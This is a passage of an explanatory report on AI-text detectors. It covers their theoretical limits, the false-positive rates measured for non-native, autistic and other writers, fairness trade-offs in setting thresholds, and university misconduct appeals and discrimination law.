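If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that flags at most 1% of human texts can then catch at most 21% of machine texts.

The real figure can be much lower. Suppose 30% of human abstracts and 50% of machine abstracts begin by saying how important the topic is, and the two groups don't differ in any other way. TV is then 0.2. A detector that flags every abstract with this opening catches half of the machine abstracts but also flags 30% of the human ones. To reduce its false positive rate to 1%, it could flag a random one in 30 of the abstracts with this opening, but it would then catch less than 2% of the machine abstracts.

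Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to a single sample, and that a small difference becomes easy to detect with enough samples. If TV is above zero and the samples are independent, the distance between whole collections of human and machine texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The argument also covers longer texts, to the extent that a long text provides many samples of its author's habits.

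In the example, suppose someone has 100 abstracts and knows that either people wrote all of them or the model did. On average, about 30 would begin with the importance of the topic if people wrote them, and about 50 if the model did. Flagging any collection with more than 40 such beginnings would wrongly flag about 1% of the human collections and miss about 3% of the machine ones.

This helps someone investigating a website with hundreds of articles more than it helps a teacher with one essay. It also assumes that the samples are independent, but one person's texts are not independent draws from human writing in general. If a scientist always begins with the importance of the topic, all 100 abstracts will share that habit, and more samples would raise the detector's confidence in a false accusation. The sentences of a single essay are not independent either, because they share an author and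 a subject.

Neither result establishes how well detectors can work on academic text written by current models. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which nobody can calculate directly because that would require knowing how likely people and models are to write every possible text. The reply shows that a suitable detector exists in principle, but the ideal detector compares a text's exact probability under human writing with its probability under the model, and nobody knows the human probability.

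Tests of real detectors give a rough minimum for TV, which must be at least the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The specially trained detector for mathematical papers caught 92% of machine-written prose at 0.1% false positives, which implies a TV of about 0.92 or more for those texts. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught 74 of the 99 scientific imitations and flagged no human-written science, so TV was probably at least about 0.75. Both values are far above 0.2, so the theoretical limit is unlikely to be the main reason the detectors missed some of these texts.

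However, these minimums apply to many authors pooled together. The distance between one scientist's prose and a good imitation of it could be much smaller. TV could also shrink if researchers who read and edit machine text every day begin to write like it.

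## Which human writers are wrongly flagged today?

The best current detectors wrongly flag far fewer essays by non-native English writers than the seven detectors in the 2023 study, which flagged an average of 61%. But one commercial product tested in 2025 still flagged nearly a quarter of the same essays, and several free detectors flag a large share of all human writing.

Since ChatGPT's release, a detector that flags one group of writers more often than another is not necessarily biased, because that group may use AI more. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that in the 2025 admissions cycle of an American master's programme in public policy, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The researchers found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged one group more than the other among applicants from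 before ChatGPT, so most of the 2025 gap probably reflects a difference in AI use. The studies below therefore rely mostly on texts from before ChatGPT.

### The 2023 essays, tested again

Al Ali and colleagues ran the original essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 33%) and none of the 88 essays by American eighth-graders. This is a clear improvement on 2023, when even the best of the seven detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but the gap between the two groups is still large.

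With a newer model, the researchers measured average entropies (logarithms of perplexity) of 2.5 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, which correspond to perplexities of about 12 and 20 if the logarithms are natural. The study doesn't state the base, but its definition of perplexity implies natural logarithms.

The data do not support the idea that Plagramme flags the TOEFL essays because they are predictable. The correlation between an essay's entropy and Plagramme's output was between 0 and 0.04, whereas a detector that penalises predictable text should show a clearly negative correlation.

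Length may be part of the explanation. According to Turnitin, all 91 TOEFL essays have fewer than 150 words, while its own detector requires at least 300. The setting may matter too. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, criticizes researchers' usual focus on attributes of the writer, such as first language or dialect, when they look for unfairness. It argues that the conditions in which people write also affect the verdict. In the 2023 comparison, one group was writing for an English exam and the other was not.

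### Native and non-native writers in the same exam

A study by ETS, which runs the TOEFL, avoided that problem. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared native and non-native English speakers who had all taken the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They trained several detectors to distinguish test takers' essays from ChatGPT's. The detectors used perplexity as well as linguistic features from e-rater, the software ETS uses to score essays automatically.

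Jiang reports that the detectors were close to 100% accurate and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. These results are connected because a detector that rarely makes mistakes can't make many more about one group than about another.

So a detector can use perplexity as one of its inputs without harming non-native writers, at least under these very favourable conditions. The detectors were trained on many essays by non-native speakers, labelled "human", and were tested on the same kind of task. A public detector has to classify essays from unknown courses, on unknown questions, by writers whose backgrounds may be rare in its training data. The text may also come from any model, whereas these detectors only had to recognise ChatGPT's. The result is encouraging for testing organisations that can train a detector on their own essays, but it is little evidence about the products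 teachers find online.

### American school essays

The largest test of publicly available detectors is by Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English-language learners.

Twelve of the 16 detectors gave the learners' essays a higher average score, but the difference was more than 0.1 for only three: Ghostbuster (0.14), ZipPy (0.14) and one version of DeTeCtive (0.18). ZipPy and that version of DeTeCtive did worse than guessing on a benchmark of similar essays, with AUCs of 0.26 and 0.48. Desklib, a free trained classifier, had the best AUC of the 16, at 0.99, and a score difference of only 0.001.

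Stowe and colleagues also used a regression to test whether learner status still mattered when they held perplexity and length constant. Learner status significantly predicted more flags in ten detectors and fewer in two, though it mostly had little effect on the verdict. Holding perplexity constant is a strange choice because, if a detector flags learners for their essays' low perplexity, the adjustment removes part of the bias the study is meant to measure.

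The study also reports that the problem is concentrated among non-White learners. Seven detectors flagged their essays significantly more often than other essays, and one did so for White learners' essays. But the data contain 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners. The same difference is much easier to detect in the larger group, so comparing seven detectors with one exaggerates the contrast.

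*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four free detectors on about 8,000 essays from one of the same collections, half of them by English learners. It reports precision, the share of texts a detector puts in a class that belong there, and recall, the share of a class that the detector finds. Papers on detection usually treat machine text as the class to be found, but the numbers for the human essays make sense only if the class is human text. Recall is then the share of human essays that the detector correctly labels as human, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus recall.

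Desklib correctly classified 77% of the learners' essays and 99% of the machine-written versions of them. Given 100 essays of each kind, it would wrongly flag 23 human essays and correctly flag 99 machine-written ones. About 81% of its flags would therefore be correct, compared with the 82% reported in the paper.

| Detector | English learners' essays flagged | Other students' essays flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
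| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

The fourth detector, E5, flagged roughly 70–80% of both groups, but the paper's figures for human and machine text are inconsistent about which group it treated worse.

All three detectors in the table wrongly flagged learners more often than native speakers. For RADAR and ZipPy, though, the gap is small relative to the overall error rate, so native speakers were wrongly flagged almost as often.

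Desklib's results in the two studies seem to conflict, with a gap of 8 percentage points in one and almost none in the other. The most likely reason is that the studies used different thresholds. Basu and colleagues used each detector's default threshold, while Stowe and colleagues used a sample of similar essays to set thresholds that made the false-positive and false-negative rates equal. A school that downloads a free detector and runs it without changing the settings is using the default threshold, as Basu and colleagues did.

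Another study appears to show the opposite of bias against non-native writers. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) tested free detectors on essays by 2,569 students, mostly Asian learners of English, and on machine-written imitations of those essays. Language proficiency affected the accuracy of every detector. After adjustment for other factors, Binoculars was about 95% accurate for learners of English as a foreign language and 90% for native speakers.

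Binoculars' lower accuracy on the "native" group is almost no evidence about false accusations, because the accuracy figure pools human and machine texts. Each of 12 models wrote as many essays as the students did, so machine texts outnumber human ones by 12 to 1. Binoculars may have done worse on this group only because it missed more of the essays in which a model played a native speaker. The group also included just 73 real native speakers.

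### Commercial detectors

Turnitin responded to the 2023 study by testing its own detector on essays from three public collections that it had not used for training. For native and non-native writers separately, it tested up to 2,000 short texts (150–299 words) and up to 2,000 long ones (300 words or more).

For the long texts, both groups had false-positive rates slightly above Turnitin's target of 1%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. For the short texts, the gap was larger and the rates were significantly above the target. Turnitin concludes that its detector shows no significant bias on submissions that meet its 300-word minimum.

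That conclusion is reasonable for large biases. With 2,000 essays per group and error rates around 1%, chance can produce a difference of about 0.6 percentage points. The test could therefore have missed a gap between 1.5% of non-native writers flagged and 1% of native ones, but not a gap close to the size of the one from 2023. Turnitin has a stake in the result, and the test covers the version it was selling in 2023. Most of the non-native texts were short persuasive or informative pieces, because Turnitin could not find a suitable public collection of full-length university papers by both groups.

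The best independent evidence on commercial detectors comes from the admissions essays studied in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. Applicants wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words each, and those who had not attended an English-language university also submitted a score from an English test such as the TOEFL or IELTS. On applications from 2020 to 2022, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. These figures count only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts and Pangram's "AI" verdicts. The paper reports no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or those who took a language test.

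The rates per essay must be lower still, because each applicant had five chances to be flagged. The standard errors in the study imply roughly 3,500 applicants over those three years, so Pangram's 0.3% amounts to about ten people, too few to show much about bias. The applicants were competing for a place at a selective graduate school, so few of them can have been weak writers of English. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.

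Users can easily undo these low rates. If "Mixed" verdicts count as flags, Pangram wrongly flagged 6.3% of applicants in 2020, 7.2% in 2021 and 11.9% in 2022. (ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so a few of the last group may have used it, but hardly enough to matter.)

### Czech

If limited vocabulary alone explained these false flags, non-native writers of any language should produce more predictable text than native ones. Al Ali and colleagues tested this in Czech, comparing 450 essays by foreign students who had studied the language for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking schoolchildren. The foreign students' most common first language was Russian, followed by Chinese.

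The Czech result was the reverse of the English one. The non-native essays had a higher average entropy than the native ones (3.48 versus 3.19, or perplexities of about 32 and 24; p < 10⁻¹⁴). In these essays, errors evidently raised perplexity more than a limited vocabulary lowered it. The researchers suggest that Czech, with its many word endings, offers more opportunities for mistakes than English does.

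A second comparison fits this explanation. In 29 essays by proficient non-native writers, average entropy was 2.97, significantly lower than in the first non-native group. That average was not significantly different from the 2.85 in 29 essays by native speakers aged 16 to 18.

The researchers then tested three kinds of detector: a simple classifier that uses only how often each word appears in a text, a classifier based on the Czech language model RobeCzech, and Plagramme. The first two were trained on Czech journalism, non-fiction and fiction, paired with text by GPT-4o. The table gives the share of human texts that each detector flagged.

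| Human texts | Word-frequency classifier | RobeCzech classifier | Plagramme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays by foreign students | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Essays by native schoolchildren | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Essays by proficient non-native writers | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Essays by native speakers aged 16–18 | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts from 2020–2021 | 80.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

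None of the three detectors consistently flagged non-native writers more often than native ones. The RobeCzech classifier flagged more of the native schoolchildren than of the foreign students, but between the two more advanced groups, it flagged more of the non-native writers. The word-frequency classifier and Plagramme showed no significant difference in either comparison.

The RobeCzech figures come from a second version of that classifier. The first version flagged 47.6% of the foreign students' essays and 28.4% of the native schoolchildren's, but this apparent bias came from the non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space on the screen. Only the schoolchildren's essays contained it, and the classifier apparently associated it with human authors. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the share of schoolchildren's essays flagged rose to 57.6%, higher than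 for the foreign students. They then retrained the classifier on texts with random characters and spaces mixed in, so that it would stop relying on such differences.

Anyone comparing two collections of essays, including those of 2023, should worry that a difference in file format can look exactly like bias against a group of people.

The finding of no systematic bias is well supported for the first two detectors on the larger groups. It is weaker for the advanced groups, which have 29 essays each, and for Plagramme, which received at most 100 texts from any collection. Plagramme flagged two foreign students and one native schoolchild, which would be unsurprising even if it wrongly flagged 4% of foreign students overall. The native writers were also mostly children, so age and language background are confounded here, as they were in 2023.

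### Academic prose and short messages

Academic register alone can get a human-written text flagged. In the bottom row of the Czech table, the word-frequency classifier flagged 80.2% of 1,655 thesis abstracts from Charles University in Prague, all submitted before ChatGPT existed. It wrongly flagged only 6–9% of the essays in the two larger groups. The classifier's human training texts were mostly from newspapers and magazines, and the vocabulary of the abstracts was evidently closer to GPT-4o's than to theirs.

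The same classifier flagged 82.1% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, hardly more than the 80.2% of older abstracts it flagged, so its results are almost useless for telling whether a student used AI. A small technical change, dividing the text into tokens differently, reduced the share of older abstracts flagged to 60.5%.

Plagramme flagged 4% of the older abstracts and 11% of the newer ones. The increase may well reflect real AI use, as the researchers note, but with 100 abstracts from each period it could also be chance.

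A likelihood-based detector might struggle with these abstracts for a different reason, their low perplexity. Their average entropy was 2.34, a perplexity of about 10, which was the lowest of any human collection in the Czech part of the study. GPT-4o's texts in the training collection averaged 2.14, a perplexity of about 8.5. The native schoolchildren's essays had a much higher perplexity, about 24.

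False-positive rates for English academic prose also depend on the detector. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a 2023 study of medical informatics in which false-positive rates reached about 8% for some types of journal. Park and colleagues tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native writers had written before ChatGPT, and false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 165 human science passages.

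Very short texts are even harder for detectors to classify. Basu and colleagues included tweets and text messages in three varieties of English. After the same conversion as before, Desklib's false-positive rate was 65% for Standard American English, 74% for Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and 80% for African American Vernacular English. These rates suggest a bias against the two non-standard varieties, but a detector that flags 65% of human messages even in the standard variety is useless for this purpose. E5 wrongly flagged 3% of the human-written standard messages and 65% of the Singlish ones, and it caught less than a tenth of the machine-written messages in either variety. ZipPy classified nearly all messages as human, including the machine-written ones. RADAR's published figures for the three varieties contradict each other, so no false-positive rate can be calculated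 from them.

### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics have said that others mistake their writing for AI's, and have suspected that their formal or formulaic style is to blame. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this idea on 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice.

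The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely-autistic writers and 1.5% of the others, a difference of about four flags per thousand posts. After adjustment for length, perplexity and a few other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the likely-autistic writers (odds ratio 1.25).

The autism forums had shorter posts on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on the 33,216 posts with more than 300 words, cutting each to 300. The detector flagged 1.7% of the autism-forum posts and 1.2% of the others, and the odds ratio rose to 1.50, so length does not explain the difference.

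Perplexity doesn't explain it either. The posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity and burstiness than the others, and slightly longer sentences, so the detector was not responding to the predictable style that the anecdotes would suggest.

The group labels are uncertain because nobody verified diagnoses, some people in the autism forums are not autistic, and many autistic people post in general forums. Chambers and Kelley argue that this mislabelling probably makes the measured difference smaller than the real one. That is true of random mislabelling, but the two groups also differ in topic, which could raise or lower the measured difference. Some of the posts were written after ChatGPT's release, so a few of the flags may be correct.

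The detector is also old. OpenAI released it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, to recognise text by GPT-2, so we can't infer much about Turnitin or Pangram from its error rates. But it may still be in use. When Chambers and Kelley tried a free detection website, it returned the same scores as this detector, to two decimal places. A teacher who searches for a free detector in 2026 could therefore be using the same software.

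### Is the bias unavoidable?

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that no choice of detector will remove the problem, because trained classifiers, like likelihood-based detectors, mostly measure how typical a text is. If non-native writers' prose is more typical, a detector can't correct for that without losing the signal it uses to identify machine text. As evidence, the paper reports that a simple classifier on top of an unmodified language model matched or beat Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings.

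But two detectors can be equally accurate for different reasons. When human and machine texts were considered separately in the Czech study, the average correlation between entropy and each detector's output was never stronger than 0.2. The argument also matters less when a detector separates human and machine texts almost perfectly, as the ETS detectors did, because a bias in the scores harms nobody if every human essay still falls well below the threshold. The bias would matter again if machine text moved closer to human text, because more people would then have scores near the threshold.

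Which writers are wrongly flagged depends on the detector, the language and the genre. Free detectors at their default settings are the riskiest, and many wrongly flag native writers at rates no school could accept. If users don't count "Mixed" results as flags, Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flag around 1% of writers or fewer on essays of a few hundred words, with no clear sign of a gap between native and non-native writers. Plagramme's results on the TOEFL essays are a reason not to assume the same of every commercial product.

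Detectors' bias against non-native writers has been found in English but not in Czech. The bias could be worse than in English for languages in which learners make few visible errors.

Genre may matter as much as the writer's first language. Error rates are highest for exam answers under 150 words, text messages and thesis abstracts, and lowest for longer essays. There is least evidence on research manuscripts by non-native writers. Park and colleagues tested only free detectors on them, and the tests of commercial detectors used student essays, admissions essays or, in Epoch AI's case, passages not grouped by the writer's first language.

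## What happens to honest writers when a score counts as evidence?

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can be wrong about far more than 1% of the people it flags. Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and its detector catches 99 of those. It also flags 9 of the 900 honest essays. So 108 writers come under suspicion, and 9 of them (8%) did nothing wrong.

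The table adds a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 75%, roughly the rate at which commercial detectors flagged scientific imitations in Epoch AI's test.

| Machine-written essays flagged | False-positive rate | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 of 100 | 1% | 9 of 900 | 8% |
| 99 of 100 | 5% | 45 of 900 | 31% |
| 75 of 100 | 1% | 9 of 900 | 11% |
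| 75 of 100 | 5% | 45 of 900 | 38% |

Style imitation does not change the number of honest writers flagged. It removes machine-written essays from the flagged pile, which makes each remaining flag weaker evidence. In general,

wrong flags ÷ correct flags = (false-positive rate ÷ detection rate) × (honest essays ÷ machine-written essays)

A university can test a detector's error rates, but it seldom knows what share of its students' essays are machine-written. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, a third of the flags would be wrong even with the better detector in the top row. If 300 were machine-written, only 2% of the flags would be wrong.

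The available estimates are rough. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) discusses Turnitin data in which 10% of Australian submissions were rated more than 80% AI-written. But that figure comes from a detector, and some of those students may have disclosed their use of AI. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which 12% of British undergraduates said they put AI-generated text straight into their work, up from 3% in 2024. The 12% is a share of students, who may have done so in only one assignment.

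Even a small false-positive rate can flag many papers wrongly. According to Do, Vanderbilt University had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. It calculated that a 1% false-positive rate implied about 750 wrongly flagged papers, and it switched the detector off. The estimate is slightly too high, because the rate applies only to papers that people wrote.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest papers and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest papers during a degree has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style persists from one paper to the next. False flags would then fall repeatedly on a smaller number of students.

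### Who can avoid a flag

Someone who submits machine text knows it might be flagged and can disguise it, but an honest writer has no reason to expect a flag. A writer with a limited English vocabulary also can't easily make their prose more varied, because they are still learning that skill.

A university that notices disguised AI texts getting past its detector may lower the threshold to catch more of them, which can also flag more honest writers. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5%, the number of honest writers flagged goes from 9 to 45.

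### One threshold, two risks

A fairly modest difference in average scores can make one group of honest writers much more likely than another to be flagged at the same threshold. Suppose the scores of honest essays by native writers follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1% of them exceed it. If the scores of honest essays by non-native writers have the same spread but average 0.68 standard deviations higher, 5% of them exceed the threshold, five times the rate for native writers.

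Suppose a university receives 8,000 essays by native writers and 2,000 by non-native writers. In both groups, 10% of the essays are machine-written, and the detector flags 99% of those.

| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest essays | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Honest essays flagged | 72 (1%) | 90 (5%) |
| Machine-written essays flagged | 792 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 8% | 31% |

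Non-native writers wrote a fifth of the essays but received more than half of the false flags. Their false-positive rate is therefore higher than the overall rate of 1.8%, and the rate for native writers is lower.

These rates are hypothetical. Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram have shown no clear gap on essays of a few hundred words. Plagramme's gap on the essays from the 2023 study was much larger than the one assumed here.

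### When fairness criteria conflict

People who call a detector fair may have different things in mind:

- Equal false-positive rates: honest writers in each group run the same risk of a flag.
- Equal reliability: a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the writer belongs to.
- Equal treatment: the same score has the same consequence for everyone.

The university above treats everyone equally but fails the other two criteria, equal false-positive rates and equal reliability. Because the two groups there submit the same share of machine text, removing the gap in false-positive rates would satisfy both. If the shares differ, the two criteria conflict.

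Suppose a university runs a detector on two groups of 1,000 essays each, and in both groups it flags 1% of human-written essays and 99% of machine-written ones. In group A, 100 essays are machine-written, so 9 of the 108 flags are wrong (8%). In group B, 300 are machine-written, so 7 of the 304 flags are wrong (2%). To make flags equally reliable by changing only group B's threshold, the university would have to lower it until the detector flagged about 27 of the group's 700 honest writers. Honest writers in group B would then face nearly four times the risk of a false flag that those in group A face, only because more of the others in their group used AI.

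In the 2025 admissions essays, GPTZero flagged far more international applicants than domestic ones, and most of the gap probably reflected real AI use. If the error rates were equal for both groups, a flag on an international applicant was more likely to be correct than one on a domestic applicant. But counting a flag more heavily against an international applicant would mean suspecting her because of where she comes from.

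In misconduct cases, equal false-positive rates seem the most important of the three, because they concern the risk to people who did nothing wrong. Equal reliability matters more to a panel deciding how much weight to give a flag.

### Separate thresholds

A university could equalise the false-positive rates in the bell-curve example by raising the threshold for non-native writers by 0.68 standard deviations. The detector would then miss more of the machine texts held to that threshold, and how many more depends on how well it worked before. Suppose the scores of machine texts have the same spread as those of honest texts. A detector that caught 99% of machine texts at the old threshold would catch 95% at the new one. If style imitation had already cut detection to 75%, the higher threshold would cut it to about 50%.

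There are other objections to setting a separate threshold for each first-language group. Two students could submit the same text and receive different verdicts. The university would need to know every student's first language, which nationality doesn't reliably indicate, and students could claim whichever language benefited them. Native speakers with limited vocabularies would get no protection, and non-native writers with excellent English would get leniency they didn't need. Setting the thresholds accurately would also take thousands of essays per group, since at a false positive rate of 1%, only two false positives would be expected in 200 honest essays.

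Raising the threshold for everyone avoids most of these problems. In the example, the false-positive rates would still be unequal but low, at 1% for non-native writers and about 0.13% for native ones, and nobody would have to classify students. However, the university would catch less machine text from everyone, and much less of the text that imitates human writing well.

### Accusations and appeals

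In July 2025, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published summaries of six complaints involving AI. In at least two of them, Turnitin had flagged an international student's work.

One of these students, a non-native speaker, said in an oral examination that they had looked up synonyms on Google. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the university treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA criticised the university for not explaining its evidence of AI use, not looking at notes and drafts, and not considering whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA upheld the complaint only in part, because the student had also received more help from another person than the rules allowed.

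The other student received a mark of zero. They had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and believed the university permitted this because English was not their first language. The OIA upheld the complaint in full. The university had not shared its evidence before the oral examination or given the student a chance to explain how they had worked.

Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) describes an autistic student whose university flagged an essay, then accepted that it was the student's own. The university later accused the student again, and cleared them after the OIA upheld their complaint. Two false accusations against the same person are unsurprising if a detector's errors depend on writing style. In another case, a student used a detector to argue that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university responded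 that such tools were unreliable, and the OIA agreed.

The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university, which must decide whether misconduct is more likely than not (the balance of probability). A score alone could often meet that standard. Even in the worst row of the first table, 62% of flagged writers had submitted machine text. A panel that convicted every flagged writer in that row would be right more often than not, but it would also punish 45 honest students. This supports the OIA's advice to weigh a detector's result against other evidence.

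The number of wrongful accusations is unknown. The OIA says it receives few complaints about AI, but suggests that students given light penalties may not complain. At Australian Catholic University, internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software*. The university called the figures substantially overstated and said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. The number of dismissals may differ from the number of wrongful accusations, because some guilty students may have been cleared and some innocent ones may not have been. One nursing student waited six months with "results withheld" on her transcript while applying for graduate jobs.

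American courts have mostly looked at procedure. The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a Chinese PhD student, over alleged AI use in an exam. The evidence included a GPTZero flag and faculty members' judgement, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026). An appeal court upheld the expulsion in February 2026 because it found substantial evidence for the decision (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*). But a New York court annulled Adelphi University's finding against student Orion Newby. According to LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, Adelphi's actions lacked a rational basis and did not substantially follow its own procedures. Newby's family told Newsday that it had spent six figures on legal costs, which few students could afford.

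Neither ruling settles whether a detector discriminates against non-native writers, but a pending case might. Thierry Rignol, a French student at Yale's business school, is suing the university for suspending him over a final exam that GPTZero had flagged. His claims include discrimination as a non-native English speaker, according to Sever's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* (2026). The court refused to let him sue anonymously, and a court also refused anonymity to a University of Michigan student, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Students who sue to clear their names may therefore have to make the accusation public.

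Public debate still relies heavily on the 2023 study. In a November 2026 speech, India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, cited its finding that detectors wrongly flagged more than three in five essays by non-native English speakers, and argued that no student should be found guilty "on the word of a machine alone" (Yadav, *AI detectors incorrectly flag essays of non-native English speakers*). *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) uses the same study to argue that British universities should suspend detectors as a main source of evidence. The best current detectors do much better, but the advice does not depend on the 2023 figure, because even a 1% false-positive rate produces wrongful accusations if a flag is enough to convict.

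### How honest writers respond

Fear of a false accusation seems to be common. In a comment on Aformeziem's article, an employee of Studiosity, which sells study support, cites a survey in which 75% of students who use AI and 81% of international students were stressed about false accusations. The company benefits from such worries, and the figures do not measure how often accusations happen.

Some writers change their style. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, whose writing sample was flagged by several detectors when she sent it to a prospective client. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. She now avoids certain words and sentence constructions, has given up the em dash, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that inconsistency will make her writing look human. The client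 told NPR that the detectors' results were not the deciding factor, so it is unclear whether McGraw lost the job because of them.

NPR does not describe McGraw as a non-native writer, and she has a professional's command of English. A writer with a smaller vocabulary would find such changes harder, and a student could lose marks for deliberate mistakes.

The alternative is to have software reword honest work, the paradox Liang and colleagues described in 2023. Rewording may not help with current detectors, which flagged most of the AI-polished letters in the later dermatology experiment. It also weakens the writer's defence, because a model has then written some of the text. The students who mentioned Google and Grammarly to their universities found that even ordinary language help can count against them.

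Researchers face a similar problem when journals screen manuscripts. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that biomedical papers in 2025 were nearly twice as likely to involve a language model if they came from countries where most people are not native English speakers. If a journal rejected every paper flagged by a perfect detector, it would therefore reject these papers nearly twice as often as others. Many of their authors may have used a model only to correct their English, in which case the journal's rule would be unfair however accurate the detector was.

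Editors can also act on a score without accusing anyone. Neil Clarke, who publishes the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that suspicious submissions should "end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects the writer's reputation, but a writer who never learns of the suspicion can't respond to it.

### What discrimination law covers

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and it protects students who are learning English. The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* applied the law to detectors in November 2024. It gives the example of a teacher who runs book reports through a free detector that often misjudges non-native writers. The detector flags the class's only two English learners, who did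 not use AI. The teacher fails both, and the principal accepts the detector's result. If someone filed a complaint, the department's Office for Civil Rights "would likely have reason to open an investigation".

The guidance never had the force of law, and the department has since marked every page of it as formally rescinded. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* dates the withdrawal to 2025.

In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) made a larger change. It ended liability for disparate impact, meaning harm that a neutral policy does to one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Running the same biased detector on everyone's essays fits that description well. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, explain that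 the Office for Civil Rights will now pursue only intentional discrimination. State civil rights laws remain in force, and Mitropoulos and Hildonen expect legal challenges to the rule.

The department argues that the old provisions allowed "demographic data alone" to establish a violation and pushed schools towards racial balancing. In *McClellan Letter to the Office of Civil Rights*, McClellan (2026) objects that the department removed a longstanding enforcement tool without giving the public a chance to comment.

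Students who sue instead face a similar obstacle. The Supreme Court has held that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, according to JD Supra's *The Department of Justice's Final Rule Eliminates Liability for Disparate Impact Discrimination*, so a high error rate for non-native writers would probably not be enough to win. Separate thresholds for native and non-native writers could even be riskier for a university than a biased detector, because the university would be intentionally treating people differently based on a trait closely tied to national origin.

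### The harm of not checking

Unchecked cheating also hurts honest students. If a course gives its top grade to the best 20 of 200 essays, and 15 of those are machine-written, 15 honest students lose a grade they would have earned. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites research for England's higher education regulator, based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. It found that students could use AI to complete many assessments to a high standard while engaging little with the work themselves. Some accusations are correct. In another of the OIA's six cases, the student had admitted using AI in a dissertation without declaring it, and the complaint failed.

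Teachers who stop using detectors will still suspect some students, and nobody measures how often those suspicions are wrong. An advocate for English learners told Najarro (*Another AI Issue for Schools to Know About*, 2023) that these students often face unconscious bias from educators about their academic abilities. A teacher who expects weak English from a student may take a good essay as evidence of cheating.

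A detector can sometimes protect such a student. In the first table's example with 75% detection and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector does not flag 916 of the 1,000 essays, and only 25 of those are machine-written. Passing the detector therefore lowers the chance that an essay is machine-written from 10% to about 3%.

But this protection depends on whose work the teacher checks. If a teacher runs every non-native writer's essay through a detector but only one in five native writers' essays, honest non-native writers are five times as likely to be flagged, even if the detector has the same false-positive rate for both groups.

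## What can schools and journals do instead of relying on a score?

Schools and journals that rely on a detector's score use writing style in place of proof of authorship, and any alternative should end that practice. A more accurate detector would wrongly accuse fewer people, but it would still use style in place of proof.

### Better detectors

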